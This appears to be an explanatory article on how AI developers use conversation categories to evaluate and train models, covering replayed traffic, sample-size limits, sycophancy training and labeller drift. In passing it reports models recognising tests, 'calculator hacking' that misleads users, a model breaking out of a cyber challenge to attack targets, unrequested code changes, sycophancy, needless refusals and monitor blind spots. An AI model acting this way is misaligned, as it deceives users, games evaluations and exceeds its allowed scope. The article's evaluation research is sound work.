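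Realism also matters because models may behave better when they recognise a test. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from a test, it classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of those from ordinary tests. Newer models may detect simulations more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected a test in 9.6% of simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. Astra still had fewer severe failures than Sol when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's reasoning showed these signs, but a model can suspect a test without showing it in its reasoning.

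### Can old public conversations replace private ones?

Outside researchers can't replay conversations from ChatGPT's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public dataset. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests how well WildChat substitutes for those logs. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 WildChat conversations, graded the new replies against 19 categories, and compared the rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic.

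Forecasts based on WildChat were more accurate than one might expect, given that its conversations were two to three years old. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, they were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. Individual forecasts were much less reliable. Across all five models, 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, so if the forecast was 10 per 100,000, the real rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 110.

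The correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.65, but some failures are thousands of times more common than others, and even a mediocre method can tell the common ones from the rare ones. Ranking models within a single category is a harder test, and the average rank correlation there was 0.57. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat at a rate similar to the real one. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better, they were right 63.9% of the time.

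The old conversations were least useful for failures that involve tools or long tasks. About 67% of the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories closest to agents' work. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all misalignment categories, so the two figures presumably use different measures. Either way, an outside auditor could use WildChat to look for harassment or hate, but not to conclude that a coding agent is safe to release.

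Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error in the misalignment categories only from 3.6 to 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, which makes sense because a grader can hardly detect concealed uncertainty without evidence that the model was uncertain.

### How many conversations are enough

Finding no failures in a sample does not mean that there are none. If the true rate of a failure is p, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent replies is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still plausible is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

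(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If 100,000 replies contain no cases, testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 per 100,000. If there are still none in 200,000 replies, that limit falls to 1.5 per 100,000.

The grader checks every reply for all 20 kinds of failure, so the full sample counts toward each one. But any of the 20 limits could be wrong, so to be 95% confident that all of them hold at once, the company needs a limit of about 6/n for each.

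Dividing the sample by what users asked for is much more costly. Suppose a company replays 200,000 conversations, finds no cases of some failure, and wants to know what this means for particular topics:

| Part of the sample | Replies | Highest plausible rate per 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All conversations | 200,000 | 1.5 |
| One of 20 equally common topics | 10,000 | 30 |
| Relationships and Personal Reflection (1.9%) | 3,800 | 79 |
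| A topic that makes up 0.1% | 200 | 1,500 |

A failure that affected one in a hundred replies on the rarest of these topics could easily be missed, since 200 replies would contain only two cases on average. The low overall limit would offer little reassurance if that topic were suicide or chemical weapons.

A taxonomy of user requests can reduce the number of conversations a company has to replay. To get the limit for a topic down to 3 per 100,000, the company needs 100,000 conversations on that topic. If the topic makes up 0.1% of traffic, a random sample would need to contain 100 million conversations. A classifier could pick out the relevant ones so that the company replays only those. To estimate the overall rate, the company would then weight each topic by its real share of traffic. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach for rare failures, deliberately choosing riskier conversations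 and correcting for this afterwards. OpenAI has built a tool called LASER that, according to its *Research and Releases*, combines small classifiers with reasoning models to find the most useful conversations for safety tests.

All these limits assume that future users will resemble past ones and that the grader catches every case. If it catches only half, each limit doubles. No random sample of practical size will find the rarest failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million, which is why OpenAI continues to use difficult prompts and has people try to provoke bad behaviour.

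### Failures that nobody has named

A fixed list can produce reassuring results because the relevant failure isn't on it. Before anyone had named calculator hacking, GPT-5.1 could have passed every test on the list while misleading users in this way. The audit in step 3 is supposed to prevent that by looking for anything that seems misaligned, not just the existing categories.

Williams and colleagues ran the audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1 and found that it would have revealed calculator hacking before release. This is limited evidence, as they acknowledge, because they already knew about the behaviour and it was the most common misaligned behaviour in any of the releases they studied. The later error for GPT-5.4 also suggests that an audit could miss this kind of failure if the simulated tools made it too rare.

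Researchers audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new kind of misbehaviour. They concluded that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, or one in 35,000. This limit is about seven times higher than 3/n, the usual 95% upper limit for an event that never appears in n samples, because they assumed that the audit needs at least ten examples to notice a pattern and allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. Allowing for ten kinds meant requiring a 99.5% chance of noticing each one, instead of 95%. A pattern has to appear 20 times on average to have a 99.5% chance of appearing at least ten times, and 20 in 700,000 is one in 35,000. The limit holds only if the audit always notices a pattern that appears at least ten times, which nobody has shown.

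For GPT-5.5, OpenAI tested this kind of assumption. It took examples of severe coding-agent misbehaviour that its monitoring model could already recognise, deleted the relevant category from the monitor's instructions, and had the monitor rate the examples again. The monitor still gave 95% of them a severity of at least 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. But it rated fewer than half of them 3 or higher, and OpenAI's staff mainly review cases rated 3 or 4. So the monitor would probably detect most severe failures of an unknown kind, but staff would not review most of them. OpenAI says it is working on extra checks for unusual cases with lower ratings.

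Grouping the flagged cases can also reveal patterns that the original categories hide. OpenAI grouped flagged cases from GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 by the user's situation and what the model did wrong. This showed, for example, that GPT-5.5 more often started making changes when the user had only asked a question. After human review, the groups covered 86.4% of the flagged cases. The remaining 13.6% would be a sensible place to look for new kinds of misbehavior, as calculator hacking once was.

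By September 2026, OpenAI had increased the number of categories for coding agents from six to 11. More categories describe the failures better but leave fewer cases in each. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 34 severe flags, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That difference is too large to be luck, but the 34 flags average only about three per category. For a category with three flags, the true average could be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, so the simulation can't show which kinds of severe failure became less common.

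Developers can also test models without a list. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, then had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Their ranking of the models almost matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests for serious misbehaviour in artificial conversations. They are unsure whether this means everyday failures predict serious ones or both methods mostly measure general quality. The judge is an OpenAI model, so it may also favour OpenAI's models. A single score for everything that might be wrong is useful for ranking models, but it doesn't show developers what to fix.

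Even a perfect audit can find only the behavior that the replayed situations bring out. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra very hard simulated cybersecurity challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went outside the challenge to attack simulated targets, sometimes by trying to get malicious code into other people's software. Ordinary coding tasks rarely put a model in that position, so replaying them would probably not have revealed these attacks. Astra also often considered whether the environment was simulated, and the institute does not yet know how much this affected its behavior.

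## Turning categories into training data

Once tests or monitoring show that a model handles some kind of request badly, the company can try to fix the problem with training. Categories can help in three ways. People or models can write new examples of the requests the model handles badly. The company can also use category labels to choose which existing examples to train on, and in what proportions. Or it can train the safety classifier that checks conversations, instead of the assistant.

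### Writing new examples by topic

Anthropic used the first method to address needless refusals, as Tamkin and colleagues described in their 2024 interview. The team looked for Clio clusters in which Claude refused unusually often and judged whether refusing made sense for that topic. If it didn't, Anthropic trained on new examples written by people and models, not on the users' conversations.

A high refusal rate can be appropriate, since a model may refuse because it shouldn't help or because it can't. If users often ask an assistant with no internet access to book a restaurant, it should refuse, and training it on responses that accept these requests would teach it to claim it can do things it can't.

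Working only from topics can also produce training data that covers the right topic but misses the cause of the problem. Suppose Claude refuses 8% of CV requests because they contain phone numbers. The writers know only that the topic is employment gaps, so they may write questions without any phone numbers. Asking the labeller a second question, about the reason Claude gave for refusing, could fix this without showing anyone a CV.

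Needless refusals are now rare in Anthropic's own tests. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, refused 0.075% of harmless requests about suicide and self-harm, such as questions about prevention research. Anthropic reports that the later Claude Opus 5 has one of the lowest rates of needless refusal of any recent model. Many other parts of training changed over the same period, so it is unclear how much the topic-based examples contributed.

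For sensitive conversations, OpenAI writes detailed guides, which it calls "taxonomies", describing what such conversations look like and what the model should and shouldn't do in them. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update released in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the update reduced responses that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65–80%. A writer can learn from these guides what a good answer looks like, which isn't possible from a cluster title alone. But OpenAI uses the guides both to train the model and to track its performance, so a kind of distress that they leave out could be missing from both.

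### The personal guidance study

Anthropic's study of personal guidance, published in April 2026, is probably the fullest public account of how a company went from counting requests to writing training data. Anthropic sampled a million Claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left roughly 639,000. A classifier identified 37,657 of these (about 6%) in which people asked what they should do. "Should I take this job?" would count, but a general question about employment law would not.

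Anthropic sorted these requests into nine domains taken from earlier research on advice, which covered 98% of them. Health and wellness made up 27%, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. Anthropic's post lists ethics as one of the smaller domains, but ThePrint's *Asking Claude for health or legal tips?* (2026) and Dogra's *How People are Figuring Out Life With Claude* (2026) list consumer questions instead.

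Another classifier checked for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. It would be sycophantic to tell someone that her partner is "definitely gaslighting" her after hearing only her side, or that an expensive purchase is a great investment in herself.

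Claude was sycophantic in 9% of guidance conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic decided to work on relationships first because they had the largest number of sycophantic conversations. The table gives rough estimates of these numbers, based on the published percentages. Its 4% share for spirituality is an assumption based on ThePrint's report that spirituality made up less than 5% of guidance conversations and that relationships had three times as many.

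| Domain | Share of guidance | Sycophancy rate | Sycophantic conversations | Share of all sycophancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relationships | 12% | 25% | 1,130 | 33% |
| Spirituality | 4% | 38% | 570 | 17% |
| Everything else | 84% | 5% | 1,690 | 50% |
| Total | 100% | 9% | 3,390 | 100% |

Relationships therefore supplied about a third of all the sycophantic conversations. (The percentages are rounded, so the true share could be anywhere from about 30% to 38%.)

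This ranking depends on where Anthropic drew the boundaries between domains. If it had split relationships equally into partners, family and friends, with the same sycophancy rate in each, each would have had about 380 sycophantic conversations. Spirituality would then have ranked first, and Anthropic might have started by reducing sycophancy there.

Merging domains could also have changed the target without any change in Claude's behaviour. Health, careers and finance together made up 64% of the requests. If Claude was sycophantic in 5.3% of them (the unrounded average for everything else), a single "practical decisions" domain would have had about 1,285 sycophantic conversations and pushed relationships into second place.

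Some conversations could also have been assigned to a different domain, because Anthropic counted only the most prominent one when a conversation covered several. For example, it might have counted a couple's argument about a credit card bill under either relationships or finance.

Counting conversations also treats all flattery as equally harmful. According to ThePrint, Anthropic rated 94% of legal questions as high-stakes or extremely high-stakes, along with about 80% of those on parenting, health and finance. A ranking that gave more weight to serious consequences might have put law or health first. Claude mentioned its limitations in only 72% of very high-stakes conversations. Anthropic says it plans to build evaluations for these high-stakes domains.

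### From pushback to practice scenarios

Anthropic next looked for what made Claude sycophantic in conversations about relationships. People pushed back against Claude in 21% of these conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other domains. Across all guidance conversations, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of those with pushback and 9% of those without.

These averages explain very little of the gap, though. If pushback adds nine percentage points to the sycophancy rate and occurs in an extra 6% of conversations about relationships, it raises the rate for those conversations by only about half a point. Their rate was 16 points above the average. Either Claude gives in to pushback much more readily when the subject is a relationship, or something else is causing most of the gap.

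Conversation length is one possible cause. ThePrint reports that relationship conversations averaged 22 turns and parenting conversations fewer than seven. If 22 turns means 11 replies from Claude, and each reply has a 2.6% chance of being sycophantic, about 25% of such conversations would contain at least one sycophantic reply, compared with 8–10% of conversations with three or four replies. If length is the main cause, it would make more sense to write long scenarios on every subject than to focus on relationship scenarios regardless of their length.

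Anthropic identified the kinds of pushback that tended to make Claude give in, such as criticising its first assessment or giving it a lot of one-sided detail, and used them to construct artificial conversations about relationships. For example, a man might complain that his girlfriend forgot his birthday. When Claude suggests asking her about it, he might list nine more of her failings and ask whether Claude is even listening.

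Claude wrote two replies for each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed the behaviour described in Anthropic's *Claude's constitution*, a public document written for the company's general-access models. In the birthday example, a reply that calls the girlfriend selfish should score worse than one that acknowledges the user's hurt and points out that Claude has heard only one side. Training can then make the better kind of reply more likely. But if both replies take the user's side, comparing them will teach Claude little about how to disagree.

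### The stress test

To test whether its new models were less sycophantic, Anthropic collected guidance conversations that users had shared through the feedback button, choosing ones in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. It gave each new model part of a conversation, presented the earlier replies as the new model's own (a technique called prefilling), and graded what the model wrote next. Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation, so avoiding sycophancy is harder after sycophantic replies than at the start of a conversation.

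Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance. Sycophancy also fell across guidance as a whole. Mythos Preview, another new model, improved as well. In one conversation, a person asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. Sonnet 4.6, an older model, changed its answer under pressure. Opus 4.7 said the texts weren't clingy but pointed out that the person had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

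The test can't show that the practice scenarios caused the improvement, because many other things changed between the two models. To find out, Anthropic would need to train two copies of a model that differ only in whether their training includes the scenarios. Anthropic acknowledges that it had no such comparison.

Anthropic attributes the improvement in other domains to the training generalising. That may be right, but an unrelated change that made Claude less sycophantic about everything would produce the same pattern. If sycophancy fell much more in conversations about relationships than in domains with no training scenarios, that would be some evidence that the scenarios helped.

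The choice of conversations could also favour the new model. If Anthropic picked some of them because Opus 4.6 had failed in them, some of those failures were probably bad luck, so even an identical model would do better on a second attempt. People who press the feedback button are also not typical users. Another Claude model, Sonnet 4.5, graded the responses, although staff checked a small number of the grades by hand.

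A model that argues with everyone can also have a low sycophancy rate. An earlier version of the stress test suggests this risk is real. Anthropic gave its late-2025 models a broad set of old conversations, and Haiku 4.5 corrected course in 37% of them, compared with 16.5% for Sonnet 4.5 and 10% for Opus 4.5. That test didn't select conversations in which Claude had been sycophantic, so some may have needed no correction, and the scores aren't comparable with those from 2026. Haiku scored highest because its training had emphasised pushback, which Anthropic found could feel excessive to users. A company that trains against sycophancy should therefore also measure how often the model disagrees when the user is right.

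### Whether the training signal favours the right response

New scenarios won't help much if the scores used in training favour the wrong response. Companies often get these scores from a preference model, which is trained on people's choices between responses to predict which ones they would prefer. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) named three ways an assistant might disempower its users and tested whether a preference model discourages such behaviour.

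The three categories are distorting a user's beliefs about reality, making moral judgments for them, and taking over decisions or actions that should express their own values. An assistant might confirm one user's belief that his colleagues are spying on him, tell another that his wife is a narcissist, or write every message a third sends to a woman he is dating.

Sharma and colleagues used Clio to look for these behaviours in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They mostly measured the potential for harm, because transcripts seldom show what people truly value or what they do next. Distortion of reality was the most common kind of severe case, at 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any kind were most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

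More than 95% of the labels were within one severity level of a human's. This standard is lenient on a four-level scale, because a labeller that called every conversation "mild" would fail it only on severe conversations.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted on the assistant's advice in a way that didn't fit their values, often because they regretted it. People who had apparently adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Training directly on these ratings could reward the assistant for misleading people.

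To test a preference model, Sharma and colleagues used best-of-N sampling, in which an assistant writes N responses and the researchers keep the one with the highest score. If p is the share of all responses that are disempowering, the share among the winners should be roughly:

- p, if the scores have nothing to do with disempowerment
- p^N, if the preference model always favours a response that isn't disempowering
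- 1 − (1 − p)^N, if it always favours one that is

With p at 50% and N at 4, these come to 50%, 6% and 94%. Raising N pushes the last two further apart.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations that invited disempowering replies, and the researchers kept the 360 most likely to produce them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each. The researchers used a preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, to select the best of N replies. This didn't much change the share of disempowering replies, even at high values of N. So the model didn't show the preference for disempowering replies that users' ratings suggest, but selecting replies with it wouldn't correct the problem either.

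Some of the published examples raise doubts about the category itself. In one, a tired person who has not eaten by one o'clock and has a report due at five asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One reply tells them to eat something, rest for ten minutes and then work for 45. The other gives much the same advice but says they know their situation best and asks what sounds more doable. The grader classified the first reply as disempowering, and the preference model scored it much higher (0.838 against −0.139).

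Many people would agree with the preference model, because the first reply does what the person asked and the stakes are low. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that their grader was noisy and sometimes classified replies with identical advice differently because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". A model trained to avoid this category might learn to add that phrase to every reply. It would make more sense to train on severe cases, such as confirming a delusion, and exclude low-stakes ones such as lunch.

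### Choosing and balancing existing examples

A company may have millions of training examples, many of them nearly alike. Instruction tagging is a way to choose among them. A language model reads each prompt and attaches several short tags, such as "CV writing", "career gap" and "polite tone". Software then merges tags that mean the same thing, so that "résumé help" and "CV writing" count as one subject.

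One simple procedure sorts prompts from most tags to fewest, then goes down the list and keeps a prompt only if it has a tag that no prompt already kept has. Once it has kept a prompt tagged "CV writing" and "career gap", it skips later prompts with only those tags but keeps the first one tagged "Python". This produces a small, varied set from a large, repetitive dataset.

The procedure treats the number of tags as a sign of complexity, which can be misleading. A one-line message from someone thinking about suicide might get a single tag and end up near the bottom of the list. If the tags record only subjects, the procedure might also keep a request to explain a career gap honestly and discard a request to invent a job. For safety training, the tags need to cover what the user wants as well as the subject, and each important tag needs many examples.

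Companies can also choose examples by difficulty. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) ran a group of classifiers on WildGuardMix, a public collection of safe and harmful prompts, and kept the prompts whose estimated probability of being harmful was between 35% and 65%. About 70% of the selected prompts were labeled "adversarial" in the original dataset, often because they hid a harmful goal behind a story or a role. Selecting prompts this way saves effort because people don't have to label the ones a classifier already handles with confidence.

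Labels can set the proportions of the training data too. For one of their methods, Ferrao and colleagues discarded surplus examples until half the remaining ones were harmful. Balancing gives a classifier enough harmful examples to learn from, but it can also make harm seem far more common than it is. A correction is possible if the true rate is known:

real odds of harm = classifier's odds × (odds of harm in real traffic / odds of harm in training data)

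Suppose half the training examples are harmful, but only 1% of real conversations are. If the classifier estimates a 90% chance that a conversation is harmful, its odds are 9 to 1. Multiplying by 1/99 gives real odds of about 1 to 11, or a probability of 8%. Without this correction, a team would treat many innocent people's conversations as probably harmful. The correction assumes that harmful and harmless conversations each look the same in training as in real use, which is rarely exactly true.

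### Training a safety classifier on intent

Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to find false alarms, such as the flagged Dungeons & Dragons players, one topic at a time. Ferrao and colleagues tried a more general remedy by training classifiers to write out what the user wants before classifying the request as harmful or not.

Human annotators read the difficult prompts, wrote one sentence about what each user was trying to do, and rated the harm. This produced 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts. The annotators agreed with each other only moderately on whether a prompt was harmful (κ = 0.55), and their labels matched the original dataset's for 72% of prompts.

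The researchers used these annotations to train classifiers in four ways:

1. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the human's description of the intent, followed by the label.
2. In preference learning, the model learned to favour the human's description over mistaken ones that it had generated itself. Some of the mistakes led to the wrong label, and others led to the right label for the wrong reason.
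3. In distillation, a larger model saw the correct label and the human's description and wrote a short explanation, which a smaller model then learned to imitate.
4. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own reasoning, description and label. A wrong label earned nothing. With a right label, the reward depended partly on how well the description matched the human's.

They compared the classifiers on five public benchmarks using the F1 score:

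F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of harmful prompts the classifier catches, FP is the number of harmless prompts it flags, and FN is the number of harmful prompts it misses. If a classifier catches 80 of 100 harmful prompts but also flags 20 harmless ones, its F1 is 160 / 200, or 0.8.

| Classifier | Average F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no extra training | 0.749 |
| Llama, supervised fine-tuning | 0.792 |
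| Llama, best preference-learning run | 0.812 |
| Gemma-3-12B, distillation | 0.822 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning, reward for the label only | 0.818 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning, reward for label and intent | 0.836 |
| Nemotron Safety 4B, the best existing safety classifier tested | 0.809 |
| GPT-5.4, no extra training | 0.815 |

A small model with 1,275 annotated prompts beat much larger ones, which is impressive. The best evidence that understanding intent helps comes from the two reinforcement-learning results, because both models had to describe the intent but only one was rewarded for describing it well. That reward raised the average score by 0.018. On a benchmark for overreaction to harmless prompts, the kind of mistake that affected the Dungeons & Dragons players, the score rose from 0.904 to 0.958, but it fell on two of the other four benchmarks.

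The evidence for preference learning is weaker. Ferrao and colleagues trained ten versions of their best variant. The version they chose using separate validation data scored 0.812, but the ten averaged 0.795, hardly better than supervised fine-tuning alone.

The reward for intent also depends on another model's judgment of whether two descriptions mean the same thing. On a closely related task, that model agreed less with an expert (κ = 0.48) than a second person did (κ = 0.60). A better judge might improve the results further.

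Ferrao and colleagues tested single prompts from public datasets, so it's unclear how much the method would help in long conversations with real users. Like Clio, the method can't identify an intent that the user never reveals.

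## Keeping categories valid as use changes

Companies may use the same categories for years while the requests, users and labelling models change. A category can therefore drift, meaning that its contents or the way a labeller applies it change while its name stays the same.

Suppose an assistant's "Career advice" category grows from 10% of conversations to 16% in six months. Existing users may be asking for more career advice, perhaps because of layoffs. The assistant may have gained many users who are about to leave university. The company may have switched to a newer labeller that counts CV editing as career advice, where the old one counted it as writing. Or someone may have added interview practice to the category's definition. All four changes would look the same on a chart, but only the first two would be good reasons to test the next model more thoroughly on career questions.

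### A real change in use

The ChatGPT usage study contains one of the clearest published examples of a real change. Chatterji and colleagues estimated the number of messages sent each day for work and for other purposes:

| | June 2024 | June 2025 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not for work | 238 million (53%) | 1,911 million (73%) | 8.0 times |
| For work | 213 million (47%) | 716 million (27%) | 3.4 times |

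Work messages more than tripled even though their share fell by 20 percentage points. Writing requests also at least tripled in the year to July 2025, because total messages grew more than fivefold while Writing's share fell by a third. A safety team should look at counts as well as shares, because a category with a shrinking share can still produce more harmful conversations every month.

Chatterji and colleagues had GPT-5 mini label messages from the whole period with the same prompts, including messages sent a year before that model came out, so a change of labeller can't explain these trends. They also excluded logged-out users, whose messages were in the data only from March 2025, because adding them partway through would have changed the population.

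The researchers grouped people by when they had first used ChatGPT, to separate the effect of new users from changes in existing users' habits. Among people who had joined by June 2024, the non-work share rose from about 53% at nearly the same rate as the share for all users, so newcomers could not have caused the whole shift. They did contribute, since later groups used ChatGPT somewhat more outside work, but most of the change came from within each group.

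A simple formula divides a change between the two causes:

change in overall share = Σ w̄_g · Δs_g + Σ s̄_g · Δw_g

Here w_g is the share of all messages that come from group g, and s_g is the share of that group's messages that fall in the category. A bar means the average of the values at the two dates, and Δ means the change between them. The first sum measures changing habits, and the second measures the changing mix of users.

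Suppose long-standing users go from sending 80% of messages to 50%, and the non-work share of their messages rises from 50% to 70%. Recent users go from 20% of messages to 50%, and their non-work share rises from 60% to 76%. The overall non-work share then rises from 52% to 73%. Of those 21 percentage points, 18.6 come from changed habits within the two groups and 2.4 from the change in the mix of users.

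Even this method can make a switch between products look like a change in what people ask for. Because the study covered only consumer accounts, an employee's work messages may leave the sample when her employer buys ChatGPT Enterprise. If her personal messages stay, her group's non-work share will rise even if she asks for the same things as before. Chatterji and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the fall in Technical Help from 12% to about 5% of messages, which is that much programming may have moved to the API and to coding agents.

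### Holidays and weekends

The dates of a sample can create an apparent trend. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, found that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic (2026) attributes some of the fall in coursework to winter breaks in some countries, and says that a rise in signups brought in more casual users.

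If the only change had been fewer students, the shares of other uses would have grown in proportion, with work rising from 46% to 50% and personal use from 35% to 38%. But work stayed at about 46%, so roughly four points of the rise in personal use need another explanation.

New users probably account for only part of the rise in personal use. In February, personal use made up 38% of conversations for people who had signed up a year earlier and 44% for the newest users. Given that six-point gap, a 20-point increase in the newest users' share of conversations would raise overall personal use by only 1.2 points.

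Comparing February with the previous February would remove most of the effect of school holidays. The mix of weekdays and weekends in a sample also affects the results. In the June 2026 edition of the Index, Anthropic (2026) reports that personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. If every day had the same number of conversations, personal use would make up about 38% of a ten-day sample with one weekend and about 41% of one with two.

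Earlier editions used seven-day samples, which avoid this problem but can still fall in an unusual week. Tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Anthropic now samples continuously, which makes such spikes much easier to recognise.

### Replacing the labeller

Anthropic has changed the labeller for its Economic Index more than once. The Index divides most conversations into automation, in which the user hands over a task, and augmentation, in which the user learns from Claude, works on something with it or asks it to check a draft. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that automation had overtaken augmentation for the first time, making up 49% of conversations in August 2025 compared with about 47% for augmentation.

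For that edition, Claude Sonnet 4 replaced Sonnet 3.7 as the labeller. Appel and colleagues also ran the old labeller on the August conversations, and it put automation at 45%, compared with 49% for the new one. They concluded that the upward trend was real, which seems right, since automation had been at 41% in January. But the change of labeller accounts for four of the eight points of growth since then.

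It probably also explains the headline. About 4% of the August conversations fitted neither type. If the old labeller had left a similar share unclassified, augmentation would have been about 51%, still well ahead.

Some of the detailed trends look even less certain. Appel and colleagues report that tasks involving new code rose from 4.1% to 8.6% of use while debugging fell from 16.1% to 13.3%, and suggest that models may have become more reliable. But three-quarters of the rise came from one category, "write new programs or modify existing programs", which could easily include debugging.

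Two nearly identical categories for fixing software errors also moved in opposite directions. One rose from 2.5% to 3.8%, and the other fell from 4.8% to 2.7%. Changes in what users asked for probably didn't cause this. The new labeller may have put requests in one category that the old labeller would have put in the other. The combined share, which fell from 7.3% to 6.5%, is safer to interpret.

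By the next edition, automation had fallen back to 45% and augmentation had risen to 52%. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that new features such as file creation and memory had encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. That edition also switched labellers again, to Sonnet 4.5. They say in a note that changing models tends to have modest effects, but the previous switch had moved automation by four points, as much as it fell this time. Nobody can tell how much of the reversal was real without running both labellers on the November conversations.

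### Running both labellers on the same sample

Suppose the old labeller classifies 10% of March conversations as career advice, and the new one classifies 16% of September conversations that way. The company then runs the new labeller on the March conversations and gets 13%.

| | March conversations | September conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old labeller | 10% | |
| New labeller | 13% | 16% |

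The March conversations are the same in both rows, so the three-point difference between 10% and 13% must come from the labeller. The difference between 13% and 16% comes from a change in the conversations. So of the apparent six-point rise, three points come from the labeller and three from use. (The company would still need to compare groups of users to find out whether those last three points reflect new habits or new people.)

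Filling in the empty cell can change the answer. If the old labeller gives 12% for September, then use rose by only two points by that labeller's standard, and the change of labeller accounts for the other four. The two answers could differ if the new labeller counts CV editing as career advice and CV editing has become more common. The labellers measure slightly different things, so neither answer is wrong. The company could report that use rose by two to three points.

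The total can also hide many changes to individual labels. Suppose the March sample contains 10,000 conversations:

| | New labeller: career advice | New labeller: something else | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old labeller: career advice | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Old labeller: something else | 600 | 8,400 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,300 | 8,700 | 10,000 |

The category grew by three percentage points, but 900 conversations (9%) changed labels. Authorised staff should read some of them to find out whether the new labeller is correcting old mistakes or making new ones.

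The margin of error for the labeller's effect depends mainly on how many labels changed:

margin = 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Here b and c are the numbers of conversations that moved into and out of the category, and n is the sample size. When b is 600, c is 300 and n is 10,000, the margin is 0.6 percentage points. With a tenth as many conversations, it would be nearly two points, too imprecise to measure a three-point effect well.

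The company can only do this if it still has the March conversations. Users may have deleted some, and the company's privacy rules may require it to delete the rest. It is safer to run both labellers on new conversations for a month before retiring the old one. If the company puts off the comparison, the old model may no longer be available.

### Changing the definition

People often change a definition without intending to. A reviewer may start by counting every request about a CV as career advice. After reading fifty of them, she may decide that formatting requests belong under writing. This is known as criteria drift, and it often improves the definition, because people can't anticipate every borderline case. But if she labels the March sample before changing her mind and the September sample afterwards, career advice will appear to have declined.

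Changes in what counts as one item can have the same effect. A long coding project in a chat window is one conversation, but Anthropic says that Claude Code splits such work into smaller API calls and that its labeller treats these as distinct tasks. A programmer who moves from chat to Claude Code could therefore generate dozens of labelled items instead of one for the same work. The June 2026 edition also combined ordinary chats with Cowork, which people use for longer tasks, so its figures don't directly continue the older Claude.ai series.

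Different denominators can cause confusion even within one report. The January 2026 edition puts computer and mathematical tasks at 46% of API traffic in one chapter and 52% in another, for the same week, presumably because the chapters leave out different records. A reader who compares either number with another edition's figure for the same tasks could easily find a trend that isn't there.

A category can also become less useful even when everyone applies it consistently. In the Index, "directive" means that the user hands over a task with little back-and-forth. That covers both a request to translate a paragraph, which leaves Claude almost nothing to decide, and a request to build an entire application. For the January edition, Appel and colleagues kept the original types and added a separate measure of how much Claude decides for itself. This let them describe newer uses without ending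 the old series.

### Why clusters from different runs don't match

Categories discovered by clustering are even harder to compare over time. Two runs on the same conversations produce somewhat different clusters, and adding new conversations can change the boundaries of existing clusters.

In a simplified case, summaries lie on a line and k-means divides them into two clusters. In March, three requests about career gaps lie at 1, 2 and 3, and two about cover letters lie at 10 and 12. The best division puts the career gap requests in one cluster and the cover letter requests in the other.

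By September, people have also started practising job interviews with the assistant, which adds summaries at 20, 21 and 22. The best division now puts the interviews in one cluster and everything else in the other, with a sum of squared distances of 103, compared with 126 for grouping the cover letters with the interviews. The cluster containing career gaps has grown from three requests to five, although nobody has asked anything new about career gaps or cover letters.

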